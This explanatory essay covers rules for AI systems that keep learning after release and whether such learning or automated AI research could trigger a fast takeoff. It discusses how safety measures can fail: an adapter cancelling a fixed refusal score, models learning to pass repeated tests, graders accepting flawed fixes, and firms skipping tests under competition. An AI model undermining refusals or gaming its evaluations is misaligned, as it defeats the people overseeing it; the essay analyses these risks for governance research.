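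This approach suits a device with one task and a correct answer for every case. The maker of a general chatbot would struggle to list the changes to expect from millions of conversations, let alone set a pass mark for each.

### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more than medicine. It defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", according to a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Because of the word "may", a model with frozen weights can also qualify. The definition doesn't mention weights, and the European Commission's *Recital 128* explains "learn" in similarly broad terms, as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. On a literal reading, an assistant that changes its behaviour because of its notes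 might count as learning too.

The stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before releasing one, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight. If someone later makes a substantial modification, the law treats the result as a new system, which needs a new assessment. A change is a substantial modification if the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan it and it does either of two things:

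- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements;
- it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The FDA's approach is similar, but the FDA itself reviews the American plan, while the provider carries out many of the European assessments.

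Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, this is less clear, because retraining can also change the system's accuracy for different groups of people. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, but its examples are useful regardless of those companies' interests.

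Whether an update needs a new assessment depends largely on what the provider wrote down at the start. Suppose it planned monthly retraining and promised that the shares of good male and female applicants wrongly rejected would differ by no more than 2 percentage points. The provider can continue if the March update widens the gap to 1.5 points, but if the April update widens it to 4, the change is outside the plan and may well require a new assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one leaves room for later changes, but a provider that promises very little in it could let the system drift a long way while still meeting its commitments.

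### Feedback loops and chains of systems

Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a hiring system wrongly ranks applicants from one district low, few of them will be hired. If the system then learns from the records of successful employees, which include hardly anyone from that district, it will rank the next applicants from there even lower. Testing each version for accuracy on these records could miss the problem, because earlier versions helped produce the records.

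Testing each system separately can also miss problems. Schnurr imagines a hospital where system A estimates patients' risk before surgery, B suggests doses of anaesthetic, and C raises the alarm if a patient gets worse on the ward. B and C use A's estimates. A's maker retrains it on newer data, within an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But B and C were set up for the old estimates. If A now puts a patient in a lower risk class, C may wait longer before raising the alarm. The hospital's systems as a whole now behave differently, even if no maker has made a substantial modification.

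A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT isn't normally a high-risk system, so it has no initial conformity assessment to compare later versions against. A company that builds a CV-filtering tool on it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must have the tool assessed. Schnurr finds it less clear whether the same duties apply if staff only ask the chatbot to summarise CVs. The AI Act's rules on continued learning would therefore do little to control a coding model like Composer in its ordinary use.

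### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, affects learning systems mainly by delaying the high-risk duties. For uses such as hiring and education, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation did not change the definitions of an AI system or a substantial modification.

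A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new duties until its maker significantly changes its design. The recital that explains this doesn't cover learning. If a company releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and retrains it every month, it is unclear when the retraining would count as a significant change in design.

The amendments also allow more companies to use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They mention cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, so access to such data could help developers detect feedback loops like the one in the hiring example.

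Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after release. According to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this is key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. The original Act provided for a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

### Limits, logs and separate parts

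The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and testing it again if it drifts further. The limit could apply to the weights or to the behaviour. Weights are easy to compare, but the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how differently the models behave. If the taxi model charges w dollars a kilometre in city A and w + v in city B, raising w by 0.5 and lowering v by 0.5 leaves city B's fares unchanged. Raising both by 0.5 adds a dollar per kilometre there, although the weights have moved just as far.

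A limit on behaviour seems better. For example, a regulator could require a model to keep refusing at least 98% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. But such a limit covers only the behaviours that somebody thought to test.

Logs of what a model learned would help investigators after an accident. If CodeBot began writing insecure code in May, they could look for the sessions that taught it to do so. But to be useful, the logs might have to include the sessions themselves, some of them private, and be stored for months, which would conflict with letting customers delete their data. Logs can also help prevent an accident only if someone reviews them in time.

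The essay's third suggestion is to keep safety behaviour in parts of the model that stay fixed and let only the other parts learn. Freezing some weights isn't enough. Suppose the fixed part gives a dangerous request a refusal score of 0.8, and the model refuses anything above 0.5. If an adapter learns to subtract 0.4 from the score, the model complies, although the fixed part hasn't changed. A separate filter that checks the finished answer is harder to override. Pacchiardi and colleagues think such filters will remain useful for things like toxic language, but expect them to miss new abilities or detect them too late.

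Researchers might instead check the model's internal workings. If they knew which features of the network produce refusals, perhaps 50 of them, they could check after each update that these still worked. The essay acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet; present methods describe models that don't change.

### Testing the path a model may take

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a model changes as well as what it can do at release. Evaluators would let copies of the model learn from many simulated users over many sessions. They would pause the learning at intervals, test each copy, and use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed model will change. Pausing also addresses a concern in the Oxford essay that a model tested continually might learn to pass the tests. If evaluators test a frozen copy and keep the test out of the training data, the model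 can't learn directly from the test.

Predicting how the model will change may be the hard part. Two copies that start out almost identical could end up behaving very differently, just as tiny errors can ruin a long-range weather forecast. A rare sequence of real conversations could also lead to harmful behavior even if every simulated history ends well. Pacchiardi and colleagues have not run the experiment, and they leave open how large both problems are. In the meantime, they recommend designs that stop learning after a set amount of experience, or that pause learning and restore an earlier state when the model becomes unpredictable.

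### Regular inspections and the case for waiting

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that checking a model once, between training and release, will make little sense when the base model updates every day. If governments want safety evaluations, he suggests they inspect providers every month or quarter. He also thinks it would be unwise to set safety rules in stone now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year, and the rules could entrench an outdated approach.

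Inspections would catch slow changes that a single test before release can't, but they would leave long gaps. A model that gets a new version every five hours goes through 144 versions in 30 days and 432 in 90. With monthly inspections alone, OpenAI could have released and withdrawn the faulty GPT-4o update without inspecting it. Inspections therefore work better alongside tests of each version than in place of them.

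Patel is right that a rule built around one moment of release would become outdated. But the American and European rules on learning systems already avoid that mistake, at least for high-risk products. They require the maker to explain how a device will learn and to set the limits, so the regulator doesn't have to know this in advance. His argument is strongest against detailed technical requirements, such as a fixed list of tests, and much weaker against a general duty to state what may change, test for it and report problems.

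### Can developers just test every checkpoint?

If a developer releases each new checkpoint only after it passes the developer's tests, the model in use has always been tested. Cursor does this with Composer, as often as every five hours. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts that the leading developers already release updates as separate, tested versions, and in January 2026 it thought continual learning at scale was still fairly distant for their models. Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude providers' new releases from their argument.

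This is a good answer to the claim that learning from users makes testing impossible. Its main weakness is that five hours is enough for automated tests but probably not for expert questioning about biological weapons. A developer could run the automated tests on every checkpoint and the expert ones once a month, and limit how far the model may drift between expert tests. The expert results would then be somewhat out of date, but the developer would know how far the model had drifted since then on whatever measure the limit uses.

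Testing costs more when each customer has a separate model. If the tests take half an hour of computing per adapter, 1,000 adapters need 500 hours every night. A provider could pay for that computing, but its staff couldn't study 1,000 sets of results each morning. A model like Titans changes as it reads, so there is no time to test it between the update and the answer. Evaluators can still test its starting weights and update rule together by giving it long and hostile documents. Its fast weights normally reset after each input, so any harm they cause should end there unless an operator saves them.

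The tests also have to measure the right things, as OpenAI found when it had to roll back a version of GPT-4o that had passed its tests. Developers must also be willing to wait for the results. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it until June. He argues that if models learned mainly from use, such a delay would give a competitor four months of extra learning, so companies would feel pressure to release sooner. This seems to count against his advice to wait before making rules, because a company is more likely to accept a delay for testing if its competitors have to accept it too.

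### The four questions

Both sets of rules are about changes after a product goes on sale. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't distinguish between changes that happen while the model computes an answer and changes that happen between answers, so whether a model changes during inference matters more to engineers than to regulators.

An approved update can stay in use until the next one and reach every hospital that uses the device. It can also affect patients through other systems, as the hospital example shows.

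The maker directs the learning, as the rules more or less require. The maker has to describe the changes in advance, which it can't do if the system chooses what to learn.

The same requirement would slow any learning that speeds up later improvement. If the stroke software found a better way to train itself, that way would probably differ from the method in the approved plan, so the maker would have to go back to the FDA before using it. General chatbots and coding models face no equivalent check.

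## Whether learning from deployment could cause a fast takeoff

Without a regulator to approve each update, how fast a chatbot improves depends mainly on how well it learns. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that a future AI system able to learn on the job might become a superintelligence "quite rapidly", even if researchers found no better algorithms after that. Such rapid improvement could amount to a fast takeoff.

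### One model learns every job

Patel's scenario has four steps:

1. An AI system learns at work as well as a person does.
2. Companies employ many copies of it in different jobs.
3. The developer merges what the copies have learned into one model.
4. Every new copy starts with the knowledge of all the others.

Suppose 10,000 copies each spend a month in a different job, one in a pharmacy, another in a tax office. After the merge, every copy has 10,000 months of experience, or more than 800 years. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" because the learning happens across the economy, whereas in most accounts of an explosion, AI systems build their successors inside a laboratory.

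The scenario explains how a model could learn every job more readily than how it could become far better than people at each one. A month in a pharmacy might turn a quick learner into a competent junior. To go well beyond the best pharmacists, the model would need to learn things they haven't learned, perhaps by comparing results across thousands of pharmacies.

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person. Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still put human-level continual learning five to ten years away. He doubted that the first company to make progress on it would leave the others behind, because the early versions would be partial and rivals would work out how they functioned and copy them. The returns would probably diminish too. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, but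 the millionth might see little that the others had missed.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel put more weight on the leader's advantage. The company with the best model attracts more users, who give it harder work and more feedback, which improves the model further. Both views can be right if each extra copy adds less to what the model learns but the leader keeps getting new kinds of work. Patel doesn't say which effect would be stronger.

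*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast published in 2025, also features a model that never stops learning, but this one does so without learning from public users. A company called OpenBrain updates the weights of its model, Agent-2, every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. OpenBrain also spends billions of dollars on recordings of people solving long tasks, and trains Agent-2 on video games, coding problems and research problems. It keeps the model internal at first, so public use contributes nothing to the training.

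### A simple model of repeated gains

Suppose a developer releases a model, collects experience and retrains the model, over and over. The first cycle makes the model 2% better, and each later gain is k times the one before. If k is 0.8, the gains are 2%, 1.6%, 1.28% and so on, and together they approach

2% / (1 − 0.8) = 10%

If k is 1, the model gains 2% in every cycle. If k is 1.05, the gains grow, reaching about 23% per cycle after 50 cycles. The table compounds the gains, because each builds on the last, and shows the model's ability as a multiple of its starting level.

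| k | After 10 cycles | After 50 cycles | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 1.21 | 2.19 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 2.69 | No limit |
| 1.05 | 1.28 | 52 | No limit |

Shorter cycles let a model improve sooner, but they don't raise the limit on its total improvement, which exists whenever k is below 1. Ten cycles take about two days if each lasts five hours, as at Cursor, and ten months if each lasts a month. A model with k = 0.8 ends up about 10% better either way.

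The length of the cycle still matters a great deal when k is close to 1. At k = 0.99, the model's ability approaches a limit more than seven times its starting level. At k = 1, a gain of 2% every five hours would double the model's ability in about a week, while a gain of 2% a month would take almost three years to do so.

Dividing the cycles into shorter ones would raise k, though, without increasing the total gain. If the developer split each cycle in two, k would go from 0.8 to about 0.89, but each gain would be roughly half as large, so the total would still be 10%.

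A more realistic model leads to the same threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates a reproduction number, similar in spirit to the one that epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI ability raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the fraction of this effect that survives testing, training and release to reach the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below. The delay between cycles affects only how fast this happens. More researchers or chips can also speed up progress without moving R across this threshold.

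In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a is 3, χ starts at 0.5 and σ starts at 2, so R begins at 0.75. R rises a little above 1 as more of each gain reaches the next model, then falls back as progress gets harder, so an explosion can start and then stop. In another scenario, R never reaches 1, yet feedback still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years, from year 96 to year 74. Burtsev chose these settings for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts, but the second scenario suggests that feedback can matter even when R stays below 1.

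### What could raise or lower k

Cursor hasn't published Composer's gains for each cycle, so we can't calculate its k. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, even the agent with a perfect judge stopped improving after about a week, which hints that k is well below 1. But the agent never had to do a new kind of job, and new jobs are central to Patel's scenario.

Merging lowers k if some of the lessons get lost. Suppose each gain would let the copies learn 1.2 times as much in the next cycle, but the merged model retains only two thirds of what they learned. Then k is 1.2 × 2/3 = 0.8, and the process levels off instead of accelerating. Patel reports that the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested specialised agents could bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on them in batches. Nobody knows what fraction of the lessons such a model would retain.

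Adding copies also brings diminishing returns, because more of what they see has already been learned. Suppose a dangerous drug interaction occurs once in 100,000 prescriptions and each pharmacy copy handles 100 a day. On average, one copy would take almost three years to see a case, a thousand copies would see one a day, and a million would see a thousand a day. After the first few cases, there is little left to learn about that interaction. The million copies would also find rarer interactions, but each would affect fewer patients. Patel suspects that learning follows a power law in the number of copies. If the total learned grew with the square root of that number, a thousand times as many copies would learn only about 32 times as much.

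New kinds of work could keep k from falling. A model that gets good at checking prescriptions might start advising doctors, which would give it cases that no pharmacy sees. For k to stay at 1 or above, each gain would have to open up at least as much useful experience as the last one did. This seems possible while a model is moving into one profession after another, but harder once it has started working in most of them.

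Slow feedback mostly lengthens the learning cycle. A coding agent can find out within minutes whether a program runs, but a planner may wait years to learn whether a new bus route was a good idea. The model tends to learn the lessons with fast feedback first, so those with slow feedback make up a growing share of what remains, and the gain per month falls. Wrong feedback is worse because it can turn gains into losses, as happened to Kongsilp's agents when they judged their own work.

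The speed of a takeoff also depends on computing power. In a reply to Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that learning from few examples might take so much computation that the rise to superintelligence wouldn't be rapid. But an AI system that learned as much per operation as a person does, he added, could become vastly superhuman on existing hardware. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. The copies also need hardware to run on while they learn, and separately trained copies cost far more to run than copies that share their weights.

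*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of Patel's loop in its models. Better AI produces more economic output, more output generates more data, and more data makes AI better. The paper calculates the loop's strength by multiplying the percentage effects along it. Suppose a 1% better model raises output by 0.5%, the stock of data eventually grows in proportion to output, and 1% more data makes the model 0.3% better. The strength is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so a 1% improvement in the model leads to a further improvement of only 0.15%. Growth is exponential if the strength is exactly 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Below 1, growth keeps slowing, though it needn't reach a fixed limit as it does with k = 0.8.

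The numbers in this example are invented because there are hardly any real ones. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on how much better AI raises output. They leave the economic loops out of their main calculation, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect those loops to be slower. So no one has yet measured how strong the loop in Patel's scenario is.

### The pressure to release early

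If models learned mainly from customers, the cost of a four-month delay like the one before Mythos's release would depend on k. Suppose two equal companies retrain every month with a first gain of 2%, and one of them releases its model four months before the other. Adding up the gains gives the early company these leads, in percentage points of the starting level:

| k | Lead when the second company releases | Lead eight months later |
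|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 1.05 | 8.6 | 12.7 |

The cautious company nearly catches up within a year if gains diminish, but if they grow, it falls further behind and has a much stronger reason to skip some tests. Companies won't know k in advance, and those that believe it is above 1 will feel pressure to skip tests even if they are wrong.

*AI 2027* describes an incentive to do the opposite. OpenBrain holds back Agent-2 partly because it is dangerous, and partly because the company wants to use it for AI research and is still making large gains from training it. Such a developer might willingly give up customers' feedback. Which incentive is stronger depends on whether a company improves its AI more by learning from customers or by doing its own research.

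### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems can also speed up AI progress by working at the companies that build them, which requires no outside users. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects this to lead to AI that learns on the job. In a reply to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he argued that once AI could do most of the coding, research would accelerate and methods for flexible learning would arrive much sooner. He gave even odds of this by the end of 2028.

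According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index shows that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work. None of the work reached the top of the scale, where Claude would find a problem, then develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

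The index has serious limits. It covers only one company, and Anthropic compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records. No standard method exists for such measurements, and using AI systems to judge AI-generated work carries a risk, as Anthropic acknowledges in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures, including how much of a laboratory's research budget goes to capital.

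The index also measures the share of work, not its speed. If the 26% were a share of project time and Claude did that part instantly, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the rest, so the real effect could be larger, but the slowest step still limits it. At Anthropic, human review has already become the bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

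### How strong is the research loop?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research.** This is how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it to 1.
- **The effect of better AI on research effort.** This is the proportional increase in effort for each extra point on the index. It is the quantity they know least about.
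- **The effect of better algorithms on AI.** Training that is 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, meaning that a one-point gain eventually leads to more than one further point. This requires each point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

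One estimate of the actual effect compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was unclear and may have been zero. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the whole increase happened over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, and the loop's strength was about 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research effort would have had to grow almost twelvefold.

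Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and other figures in their paper can change the answer:

| Increase in productivity over 16 points | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 3 times | 0.56 |
| 4 times | 10 times | 1.18 |

The twofold increase is the upper end of the range in a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The tenfold growth in efficiency is a 2026 estimate that covers the whole process of building a model. The last row keeps the growth in research effort unchanged, and with this combination the loop is already above the threshold.

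Some corrections would lower the result. Staff probably overestimate how much Claude helps them, and engineering is only part of research. Effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. If so, each unit of effort yields less than the calculation assumes.

The averaging could also hide a recent rise in the loop's strength. If all of the fourfold increase came with the last eight of the 16 points, the loop's recent strength would be about 1.1. The researchers think the effect has been growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. So 0.56 is better evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain acceleration over the past two years than that it still is.

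Even a strength above 1 might not last. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computing needs to almost nothing would halve the total, but little further gain would be possible until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They also suggest that AI could get much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code, while advancing slowly elsewhere.

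Other assessments are similarly uncertain. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judges that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that an extreme explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Detection may be hard partly because, in Burtsev's model, progress just above the threshold looks much like ordinary acceleration at first.

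### Could a data centre produce general ability?

If the research loop did take off, AI systems would get much better at AI research, but a company selling them to pharmacies and bus operators would still need them to learn the jobs in those businesses. Two essays from 2026 differ on how long that learning would take.

Forethought, a research organisation, is more optimistic about speed in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It expects AI systems inside a data centre to invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Companies would then apply this method to the rest of the economy. The learning method behind AlphaZero similarly mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience per job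 in four months. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

Forethought accepts that data shortages would slow the intelligence explosion itself. Today's models learn about a field from millions of posts and programs written by people, and none of these would cover a technique that AI had just invented. Developers also use human experts to improve training data, which gets harder once the models are better than the experts. But Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

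Forethought's reason is that the lack of data would slow every stage by about the same factor. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and the lack of data makes each take 50% longer. They now take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. If the factor instead doubled at each stage, from 1 to 2 to 4, each advance would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives plausible reasons why the factor might stay constant or even shrink as learning methods improve, but no measurements. It also concedes that a shortage of computing power could block the explosion.

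Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an isolated data centre wouldn't produce general superintelligence. In his view, AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and for most work there is nothing to practise on, so needing fewer examples wouldn't help. The internet holds vast amounts of code, which is what programmers produce. It also holds plenty of advice on negotiation, but very few complete records of negotiations with their results.

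Reed argues that simulation wouldn't solve this, because a simulated customer's wants can only come from information about customers that is already in the simulator. An AI system could raise its scores on such tests without improving at the real task. His current example is programming, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written fixes that an automatic grader accepts. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

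Reed acknowledges that the AI researchers wouldn't need to master every job in the data centre if they could invent an excellent way of learning on the job. But he doubts that they could tell a good method from a bad one without varied real problems to test it on. Forethought suggests developing a method on some digital tasks, such as mathematics and coding, then testing it on unfamiliar ones, such as specialised accounting software, and on a few real-world tasks.

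Both essays appeal to human evolution. Forethought points out that human learning evolved on the savanna and turned out to work for string theory. Reed points out that evolution had a diverse set of real problems to work with. Human learning shows that a method can transfer to tasks that played no part in its design, which supports Forethought's argument. But evolution tested people against the real world for a very long time, so their example doesn't show that anyone could design such a method mostly with software.

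The two essays predict different observable results. If Forethought is right, the amount of real experience that a new model needs to learn an unfamiliar job should fall steeply as AI research speeds up. If Reed is right, laboratory scores should climb while performance in each new line of work improves mainly after companies deploy AI there. He also expects organisations with records of real work to gain bargaining power, and AI companies to enter industries one at a time. Researchers could test the two views by giving successive models the same unfamiliar jobs and recording how many attempts each model needs to match a trained person.

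Forethought has the stronger case for AI research itself, because that research is done in the laboratory, where the AI systems can see what works. Reed's objection is much stronger for jobs that depend on customers, patients or voters. Forethought accepts that AI would need real data for those jobs, so the dispute there is largely about whether collecting it would take months or many years.

### When the laboratory's own agents are the users

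Learning from deployment and automated AI research would become one process if a laboratory trained its model on the work of its own research agents. At any one time in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If one of them found a faster way to run an experiment, and the model's weights were updated overnight to include it, all 30,000 could use it the next day. The agents would then be learning on the job, as in Patel's scenario, while working to build better AI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic does this.

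Such a system would avoid several obstacles that lower k elsewhere. The laboratory owns the records, so no customer has to consent. Many experiments produce a clear result within hours, and expert staff can correct the agents. Most importantly, some of the lessons would be about training itself, so unlike lessons about drug interactions, they could directly enlarge the gains in later cycles.

Kokotajlo's account of *AI 2027* comes close to this. In his reply to Patel, he describes developers adding a training run every week, then every day, with a growing amount of real-world data from the AI's work. In the published scenario, Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in March 2027 three data centres of Agent-2 copies produce training data while two others update the weights.

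The two loops could also strengthen each other without merging completely. Burtsev shows that several organisations can sustain acceleration together even if none of them could alone, and the same mathematics applies to two loops. For example, if a gain of 1 in either loop produces a further gain of 0.7 in that loop and 0.4 in the other, each loop would fade on its own. But when the loops are linked, a gain of 1 in each is followed by a gain of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in each, so they accelerate.

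Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system with narrow research skills might discover an efficient way for models to update their weights during deployment, which would quickly spread its progress to other kinds of work. Deployment helps research less directly. Customers' payments buy chips, and their feedback may improve general skills, but what a model learns in a pharmacy probably helps little with designing the next model.

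A fast takeoff from customers' use alone looks unlikely, at least with methods like today's, because useful experience gets scarcer, much of the feedback is slow, and few of the lessons improve how a model learns. Training on a laboratory's own research is a more credible route, but it would still depend on chips, experiments and human review.

### The four questions

In Patel's scenario, each copy changes as it works, and the shared model changes when the developer merges what the copies have learned. He leaves open whether a copy would update its weights while computing an answer or between answers. Agent-2 gets new weights once a day.

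Lessons merged into the model, including any mistaken ones, would reach every copy. They would also carry over into later versions, as long as the developer kept training the same model or could pass the lessons on to a new one.

People still direct the learning that Anthropic's index covers, since they supervise even the tasks that Claude leads. Patel's copies would direct more of their own learning, because they would notice what went well or badly at work without anyone preparing lessons for them, but the developer would still decide what to merge and when.

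A fast takeoff is the only case that depends on improvements making later improvement faster. The best available estimate for AI research inside laboratories is that this feedback loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself, though the uncertainty is large enough that the loop could be above or below that threshold. Nobody has estimated the loop's strength for learning from customers.
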